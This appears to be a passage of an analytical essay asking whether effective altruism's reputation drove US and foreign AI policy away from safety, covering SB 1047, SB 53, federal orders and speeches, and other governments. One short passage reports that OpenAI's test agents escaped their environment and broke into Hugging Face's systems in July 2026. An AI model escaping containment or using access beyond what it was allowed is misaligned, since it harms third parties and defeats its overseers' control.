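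This explanation is one-sided, and it is more comfortable for the bill's supporters to blame rich donors than their own bad reputation. But they were also well placed to hear any complaints from Newsom's staff about effective altruism, and the blog reports none. Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording people on both sides had agreed, so voter opposition does not explain the veto.

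The two explanations overlap in Tan, who was among the donors and investors the blog blamed and had mocked the bill as an effective-altruist project. The label may have reached Newsom through a donor, but there is no evidence that Tan told him the same thing.

### The bill Newsom signed

The best available test is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and two of the three earlier sponsors returned. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

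| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Last Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models |
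| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent; damages as well | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
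| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing |

SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, both had an effective-altruist connection, but Newsom signed SB 53, so he cannot have had a rule of vetoing such bills. The bills differed most in content. Wiener kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute but removed the provisions that companies had found most threatening, especially the ban on releasing a dangerous model and the heavy penalties. Judging by the Senate votes, the governor changed his position far more than the legislature did.

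Several other things changed too, which confounds the comparison. The expert advisers Newsom announced on the day of the veto, including Li, recommended in June 2025 that California require more transparency from AI companies, and signing SB 53 let him adopt their approach. By then Trump had revoked EO 14110, which strengthened the case for a state law, and the Senate had rejected a federal attempt to block such laws.

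The coalition also changed in a way that could support blaming effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the sponsor opponents had attacked most, no longer sponsored the bill. Perhaps Wiener's second coalition succeeded partly because it was harder to link to effective altruism. But the new sponsor, the Secure AI Project, was also an AI safety group, and Anthropic's support was firmer than before. If Newsom had wanted to avoid the movement's allies, the second coalition should have troubled him nearly as much as the first.

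So effective-altruist backing was not enough to block a Californian bill. The comparison cannot rule out that it made the veto of a strict bill somewhat more likely, but the changes in content and industry opposition are large enough to explain the different outcomes without that effect.

### New York and after

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives the same impression. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, on the condition that legislators amend it to more closely match California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. But a political group funded by Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had already announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, in his campaign for Congress.

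Illinois legislators also passed an AI bill, SB 315. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Audits were one of the main features of SB 1047 that Wiener had left out of SB 53. Newsom therefore accepted a version of them two years after the veto, in the same month that Trump and others attacked effective altruism by name. SB 813 came from a different senator and is a weaker test of the movement's reputation than SB 53, but it shows that audits remained politically viable despite their association with SB 1047.

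These laws show that AI legislation could pass despite effective-altruist links. The links may still have hurt, because most of the bills that became law were ones the largest companies could accept. A better generalisation from SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that governors signed when the big developers' opposition had softened. But these are only three cases, and in each the content became milder along with the opposition, so it is unclear which mattered more to the governor.

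They also make it hard to treat the SB 1047 veto as a step in the policy turn. California had no law on catastrophic AI risk before the veto, and had one a year later. Newsom delayed and weakened safety regulation, while the federal government was abandoning its main safety requirement.

But Newsom and Hochul are Democrats, and they may have cared much less about effective altruism's politics than Republican officials did. In October 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53 and before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of driving state regulation.

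## Did federal officials act because of effective altruism?

Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, almost nine months after Trump signed EO 14179. His attack therefore can't have caused the order, though it may reveal a motive officials already had. The reasons officials gave when they changed policy are better evidence than what they said afterwards. Events in 2026 provide a further test, because Anthropic, the large AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism, built a model that alarmed the administration.

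### The reasons officials gave

Vance defended the new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, nineteen days after EO 14179. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and make sure workers gained from it. He complained about European rules on privacy and online content, countries driving out reliable sources of power, and image generators that depicted George Washington as black. None of these arguments involved effective altruism, FTX or OpenAI's board.

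Vance came closest to criticising the AI safety movement when he said that incumbents, the companies that already lead a market, were very often the ones demanding the strictest rules. He said governments should ask whether such rules were "for the benefit of the incumbent". He was warning about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A safety audit might cost a large developer a tiny share of its revenue and a startup much of its budget, so the large developer could support the audit and gain from it.

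He may have been thinking of Anthropic, or of OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing in 2023. But he didn't need a scandal to reach this view, since Andreessen and Raji had both made similar arguments before the board crisis. The argument also fits effective altruists badly, because it assumes that people who ask for safety rules want to protect their profits, while the usual complaint about effective altruists is that they sincerely believe something absurd.

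Vance also accused governments, businesses and "nonprofit organizations" of pushing social agendas through AI. His examples were about the race and sex of people in generated pictures, though a listener could take "nonprofit organizations" as a reference to groups the movement had funded.

When Lutnick renamed AISI in June 2025, he could easily have criticised effective altruism, since the Biden administration had put Christiano in charge of AI safety there. Instead, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he blamed "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Neither he nor his press office mentioned effective altruism, FTX or the board crisis. This omission is only modest evidence, because press releases about a new name tend to be positive, but Lutnick was willing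 to criticise his predecessors and did so on other grounds.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

On 14 October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He was replying to a post by Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, and held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups. Fifteen days earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Vance had made much the same argument as Sacks in Paris, without naming a company.

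*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser who had helped write the AI Action Plan, shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the effective-altruist and AI safety lobby was traditionally allied with the left and angry about losing influence and credibility. Krishnan also accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country.

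Krishnan's remark that the movement had lost credibility could support the view that the scandals contributed to the policy turn, but that depends on why he thought it had lost credibility. If he meant because of FTX or the board crisis, he was connecting the scandals to the movement's weakness in Washington. If he meant because its allies had lost the 2024 election, then the loss of influence resulted from the change of government and cannot explain it.

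Officials also had other reasons to dislike Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company had repeatedly opposed a federal block on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China. Sacks denied singling the company out, noting that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. The administration would not have given that approval if effective-altruist ties had been enough to turn it against a supplier.

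Amodei replied on 21 October that there had been "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies, and said he strongly agreed with Vance that the country should maximise AI's benefits while minimising its harms. Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who had less reason to defend the company, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and Clark were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about how dangerous AI would become. If he is right, the charge of regulatory capture is wrong about their motives, although a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it.

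In November Sacks widened the attack from one company to a network of donors, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a few effective-altruist donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

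Three years after FTX went bankrupt, White House adviser David Sacks included its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in his case against the AI safety movement. But Bankman-Fried's share of the money was small. The FTX Future Fund's first $20 million for AI was 2 per cent of $1 billion. Even if the fund gave another $20 million before it collapsed, Sacks could have left Bankman-Fried out and made the same accusation against Moskovitz, whose organisation Weiss-Blatt described as "by far" the largest donor.

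Sacks's main evidence that the money had worked was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in much more than their number of AI safety charities, so the poll is poor evidence of what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. Open Philanthropy replied that it funded nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also believed in the technology's potential. Sacks could fairly answer that donors can influence news coverage without readers knowing who they are, but he would still have to explain why the most common fears were not the ones the donors were paying to publicise.

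| Date | Official | Main complaint | Effective altruism | FTX | OpenAI board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Vance | Overregulation, incumbents, ideological bias | No | No | No |
| June 2025 | Lutnick | Censorship and regulation | No | No | No |
| 14 Oct 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic's regulatory capture | No | No | No |
| Oct 2025 | Krishnan | Safety lobby's use of state laws | Yes | No | No |
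| Nov 2025 | Sacks | Donors manufacturing distrust of AI | Yes | Bankman-Fried, through research he cited | No |

The last three columns cover the four officials' policy arguments as published or reported. Effective altruism appears in them only after the reversal, when the administration was trying to stop states from writing their own rules. Trump signed his order against state AI laws a month after the "Doomer Industrial Complex" post. OpenAI's board crisis does not appear in any of the arguments, which is evidence against the view that it turned officials against AI safety.

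### Did the hostility come first?

Officials may have disliked effective altruists long before they said so in public. The day after Vance's speech, the newsletter From the New World tied it to Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. It also claimed that the AI safety movement had heavily influenced Biden's AI policy. The writer said that several people in the industry had asked him in the preceding weeks what he would like to hear from Vance. If any of them passed on his views, the administration could have known this account around the time of EO 14179. But Vance talked about incumbents and left out the donors, so either he hadn't heard that part, didn't believe it or thought it wouldn't impress an international audience.

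Sacks's earlier views would be especially informative because he advised Trump on AI from the start of the term. He had also been discussing technology and politics for years on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. A recording from 2023 or 2024 in which he blamed effective altruists for Biden's order would be much better evidence of a prior motive than anything he wrote in autumn 2025. Evidence that he had been friendly to AI regulation until FTX or the board crisis changed his mind would be better still, because if he had always opposed regulation, the scandals would not be needed to explain his position. According to Roytburg, he had long favoured leaving technology companies alone.

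There is better evidence for a simpler motive, dislike of regulation. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes the Silicon Valley investors and founders who supported Trump's return to office, including Sacks and Musk, as admiring his willingness to cut red tape and embrace cryptocurrency. People with those views would have wanted Biden's order revoked regardless of who inspired it.

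### The Mythos test

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could exploit weaknesses in software at an unprecedented pace. It gave roughly 50 companies access but did not release the model to the public. If officials had been making AI policy out of hostility to effective altruism, one would expect them to have treated Anthropic's warning as another attempt at regulatory capture.

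Federal officials took Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, published in May, reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find flaws in Microsoft's products and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to 120 companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, less than a year after Lutnick had taken "safety" out of the center's name.

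The Pentagon was meanwhile trying to have Anthropic declared a "supply chain risk" because the company would not change its contract to permit "all lawful use" of its technology. Some officials were working to remove Anthropic's models from government while others were helping agencies get around the obstacles to using them. The administration was willing to punish the company, but the dispute was over military use of Claude and did not stop officials from acting on Mythos's capabilities.

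Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that some companies wanted 14 days. The draft also proposed a "clearinghouse", formed by the Treasury, other agencies and AI companies, to find and repair weaknesses. The draft stated that it created no mandatory licence.

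Trump had invited the heads of the largest technology companies to watch him sign the order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony that day, saying the order could have been a "blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, Sacks had signalled that he could accept the draft, then raised objections late the night before and called Trump in the morning without telling his own staff. By then Sacks had left his job as AI czar for a seat on the president's science and technology advisory council.

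According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, Sacks objected that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, that reviews would delay even small updates, and that a later administration could use the system more harshly. Officials answered that the order covered only frontier models and would not bind a later president. The Washington Post also reported calls to Trump from Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* adds that Musk and Meta denied it, saying the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

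An insult about AI safety may have influenced a federal decision in this episode. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said the order was "just something doomers wanted". But the source's main explanation was that Trump "just hates regulation", and "doomer" covers many people who have nothing to do with effective altruism. Lawfare took the episode as support for the saying that policy is personnel. On that view, Sacks's opinion of effective altruism could matter a great deal, but the objections reporters attributed to him were about licensing, delay and China.

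By 2 June Trump had issued a revised order that asked companies for up to 30 days of access before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The process remained voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Even if hostility to "doomers" explains the whole difference between the two versions, it shortened the access period by 60 days and delayed the order by less than two weeks. It probably explains less than that, because companies had also lobbied for a shorter period.

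Later in June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) mentions the restriction in a summary of British worries about depending on American AI. The restriction shows that the administration did not oppose all interference with AI companies.

An improvement in effective altruism's reputation cannot explain the change in spring 2026, since officials had spent the previous autumn attacking the movement. A defender of the contributing-cause reading could fairly reply that Mythos was frightening enough to override almost any prejudice. The test therefore shows only that hostility was too weak to prevent a response to an obvious danger. Officials in January 2025 faced no such danger, so a weaker motive might have tipped the balance then.

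### From Hugging Face to "Americanism"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 23 July, two days after the companies disclosed the attack, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited it, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act.

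The Stanford Review treated the speed of the response as a sign of effective-altruist coordination and noted that both congressmen had accepted donations from Anthropic. Bills introduced within two days may well have been in preparation already, but legislators often keep a bill ready until an event draws attention to the issue. In this case the event was a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which would have happened regardless of who had donated to the congressmen.

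By August officials had proposed going further than the voluntary review. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that they had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, through which the leading AI developers would police themselves, but that the effort had stalled.

In the same month the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on *All-In*, and Sacks renewed the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the largest companies and helped smaller ones, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain size. SB 53 supports his claim about exemptions. Amodei blamed the public's distrust on the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised, not on warnings like his. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency, which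 he called a "DMV for AI" after the state vehicle licensing offices, would make models wait for approval and handicap the country against China.

The open campaign against effective altruism came in mid-September, after new warnings from people in the industry. An Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that researchers at the company thought AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and other industry leaders made similar calls. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, "The whole thing is a hoax."

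The same week, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a government campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

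Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a more specific accusation, which Forlini quotes: effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" had served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His words fit the contract dispute over "all lawful use" much better than a debate about AI catastrophe. He was angry that a supplier had told the military what it could not do, and he blamed the supplier's supposed philosophy.

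In 2025 Sacks mostly accused Anthropic of using fear to make money, but by September 2026 officials were accusing effective altruists of believing in something foreign and sinister. An official who really thought Anthropic's warnings were a commercial trick would have little reason to complain about its ideology, although people do sometimes have mixed motives. Critics seem to have picked whichever complaint suited the moment, as the label reading predicts.

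A memo that circulated in the White House later that month made the campaign's appeal clearer. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", listed Amodei among the movement's builders, and mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the memo's other complaints about abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

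This memo is one of the few documents from Trump's circle that mention the FTX scandal, but its author made little use of it. He apparently expected shrimp welfare to offend readers more than FTX's $8 billion fraud. He also thought people in the White House needed a description of the movement in September 2026, which would be odd if its scandals had guided their policy since January 2025. However, political advisers often write memos to supply arguments to people who already agree with them, so I would not give this point much weight.

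Anthropic had been denying a connection to effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". The denials are hard to reconcile fully with the ties that many of the company's early staff and funders had to the movement. But the administration's personal objections to Dario Amodei did not depend on those ties. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and Trump because, one of them told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird".

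### Federal action during the campaign

On 29 September, five days after Axios reported on the memo, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

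SB 1047 had also called for outside audits, so the administration was endorsing a weak version of one of the bill's measures in the same month that officials were attacking the movement most loudly. Trump had already chosen a voluntary system in June, before the campaign, and he disliked binding rules whoever proposed them, so hostility to the movement may not be why the version was so weak.

A day later an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), and therefore before the September campaign. This timing is evidence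 against reading it as retaliation against the people who had called for a slowdown. The investigation also covers the industry, not only the company with effective-altruist ties.

| 2026 | Capability or incident | Federal action | Attacks on safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview | CAISI gains early access to models; officials draft a review order | |
| 21 May | | Trump postpones the order | Unnamed source: "something doomers wanted" |
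| Early June | | Trump signs a voluntary 30-day review | |
| June | | Temporary limit on foreign access to Fable 5 | |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | | |
| August | | Draft order for a self-regulatory body stalls | Sacks on a "DMV for AI" |
| Mid-September | Coxon's resignation; Amodei's essay | Trump rejects a slowdown | "Americanism, not effective altruism" |
| 29–30 September | | White House accord; FTC confirms its investigation | |

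Attacks on effective altruism continued after October, some of them from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite had adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Critics on the right meanwhile accused the movement of trying to hold back the same industry. Singer wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and asked how a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

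Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded more mildly. He told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it should explain itself better. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (9 November 2026), he said the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, citing attendance at its October conference in New York, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Forlini reported in September that the campaign did not seem to be calming the public either. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

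Federal policy in 2026 followed AI capabilities more closely than attacks on effective altruists. After Mythos, officials moved toward reviewing models, and they kept that policy when the attacks intensified. Trump's rejection of a slowdown is the one clear case in which the rhetoric and the policy aligned at the same time. Forlini attributes that decision to fears of losing ground to China and of a fall in AI-related shares. Trump could have had both fears even if effective altruism had never existed.

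## Did other governments turn as well?

The FTX fraud and the fight at OpenAI were largely American stories, so other governments offer a comparison. If officials who had hardly heard of effective altruism also shifted AI policy from safety toward opportunity, then that shift can happen without an effective-altruist scandal.

If other governments turned without similar scandals, that would not prove that the United States would have done so. The comparison is useful only where foreign officials were responding to pressures that American officials also felt, such as fear of losing AI investment to other countries.

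Countries also differed in how exposed they were to the scandals. FTX had customers around the world, and Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lost US$95 million on it. Such losses gave people reason to distrust cryptocurrency, but they could discredit AI safety only where people already connected it with effective altruism. Outside the United States, that connection was most common in Britain.

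### Britain

Effective altruism developed in Oxford as well as Silicon Valley, as Matsakis noted, and by autumn 2023 the British press was writing about its influence on Rishi Sunak's government. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier on Sunak's AI advisers by the campaign group The Citizens, cited a Politico article on the subject. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) raised "the Spectre of Effective Altruism" over the taskforce that later became the UK's AI Safety Institute. In December, after the OpenAI board crisis, spiked's opinion piece *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and named Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried among their funders. Sacks made much the same argument in Washington almost two years later.

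If the scandals could turn a government against AI safety, Sunak's was a likely candidate. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that in October 2023 he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He was already reluctant to legislate, though. The New Statesman quoted him the week before the summit: "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." After the board crisis, his government seems to have moved toward legislation. *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes widespread rumours toward the end of the Conservatives' time in office that they intended to legislate on the most powerful models after all.

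Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building those models. On 26 July, three weeks after the vote, the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits* gives growth and better public services as the reasons, and cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity by up to 1.5 per cent a year. Kyle told Parliament the same day that the country "cannot afford to miss" these opportunities, according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024).

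A minister who wanted to break with the previous government's AI circle would have been unlikely to choose Clifford. TIME reported that he had helped design Sunak's taskforce in spring 2023 and became vice-chair of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board. The Citizens had already criticised him because the founders of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had invested in his firm. He helped build Britain's main AI safety institution and then wrote the country's AI growth strategy, which suggests that ministers saw safety and growth as compatible.

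Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed Clifford's 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025. He promised to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get power and planning permission more easily. Another law firm's review, Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, described a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". But in the UK government's formal response to Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers also agreed to keep funding the AI Safety Institute and said they intended to give it a basis in statute. They also promised to consult on a law covering critical risks from the most powerful models, giving spring 2025 as the date.

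On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary debates.

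Kyle kept the institute working on misuse and loss of control, the two dangers that had brought effective altruists to AI, and ruled out the social questions that mattered more to their critics on the left. He announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. A minister trying to distance himself from effective altruism would be unlikely to keep that focus or announce that partnership.

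In February 2025 The Guardian reported that British ministers had delayed their AI bill to align with the Trump administration, and the government has still not passed a law dedicated to frontier AI. The delay was the clearest British retreat from safety rules, and it came after Trump's victory.

### France and the European Union

France was the earliest case. On 10 November 2023, a week before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, French, German and Italian officials stalled negotiations on the EU's AI Act by opposing binding rules for general-purpose foundation models. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing codes of conduct instead. Critics blamed lobbying by European AI companies, especially Mistral, which former researchers at Google and Meta had founded in Paris that spring. President Macron said in December that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce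 or invent.

Effective altruism had little visible role in this argument, and the board crisis came too late to have started it. FTX had failed a year before, but Macron had reason to protect France's most promising AI company regardless of the fraud. He had also set up an AI commission in September 2023, which in March 2024 called for France to invest about €5 billion a year.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, used the OpenAI board crisis to argue for binding rules, saying it showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. On 8 December, three weeks after Altman's dismissal, negotiators agreed to binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. France had won some concessions but did not prevent the binding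 duties.

By the Paris summit, Macron was presenting the French approach as Europe's. He described a European model of AI that protected intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. His pitch also included €109 billion of promised investment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also spoke of action and optimism, and added €50 billion to the €150 billion that a group of European companies and investors had pledged.

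Von der Leyen had combined the two agendas before. In her annual address in September 2023, she quoted a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, offered European start-ups access to public supercomputers, and asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to report on Europe's competitiveness. Draghi delivered his report in September 2024, two months before the American election. He called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year and criticised the burden that EU technology rules, including the AI Act, placed on companies.

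The EU's cuts to its AI rules came later. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its September 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, denied that American pressure was the reason.

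In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to postpone the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. The final law moved the August 2026 deadline to December 2027 and the August 2027 deadline to August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). European companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late. The Commission left the duties on the most powerful models in place. So in Brussels, as in London, the rules closest to effective altruists' concerns survived better than those on ordinary harms.

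Effective altruism was mainly a specialist subject in the EU. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is one of the more direct criticisms from a European civil-society group. It objects that effective altruism and longtermism neglect AI's present harms while attracting powerful supporters and more than their share of resources. People who agreed would have wanted to keep the liability directive.

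### Canada, Japan and South Korea

The Canadian government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, before either scandal. In April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million, about 2 per cent, for a safety institute. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended the bill. His successor's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

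This is hard to blame on effective altruism. Trudeau's resignation had nothing to do with AI, and many critics already thought the bill was too vague. Solomon's remark is a clearer sign of a change in attitude, but he made it seven months after the American election.

Japan's policy had less room to change, because its government had long preferred voluntary guidelines. In February 2024 it set up an AI safety institute, and a working group of the governing party drafted a law with penalties for developers of the largest models. The draft appeared three months after the board crisis, when any damage from the crisis to the case for such rules should have been greatest. The law that Parliament passed in May 2025 promoted AI research and use and contained no penalties. It came after Trump's return, but Japan's preference for voluntary guidelines might have produced it anyway.

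South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven weeks after Trump's victory. Much of it supports industry, but it also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models and on companies using AI in sensitive areas, with a maximum fine of about US$20,000. The government later promised companies a grace period before imposing any fines. Korean legislators still passed binding rules after Americans elected a president who opposed such rules, but they kept them light enough for industry to accept.

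### What members of parliament say

These cases could be unrepresentative, since journalists write about the best-known governments. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify the responses speakers favoured, then checked its coding against 728 human judgements. Of these responses, 55.2 per cent supported adoption and investment, 21.8 per cent regulation and restriction, 20.6 per cent training and 2.3 per cent compensation for workers.

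Investment was the largest response in most of the countries. The United States leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity, but so did Canada, Taiwan and Germany, where effective altruism was a much smaller public issue.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that conservative and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in more than three-quarters of the speeches that took a clear view, while the radical left mostly described it as a threat. A move from a Democratic to a Republican administration would therefore be expected to bring more talk of opportunity, even without the FTX scandal. They also found that parties in government were more favourable to AI adoption than parties in opposition, even after adjusting for ideology, country and year. Labour's move within weeks from a manifesto promise of binding rules to a growth plan fits that pattern, although the comparison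 does not show that taking office changes a party's position.

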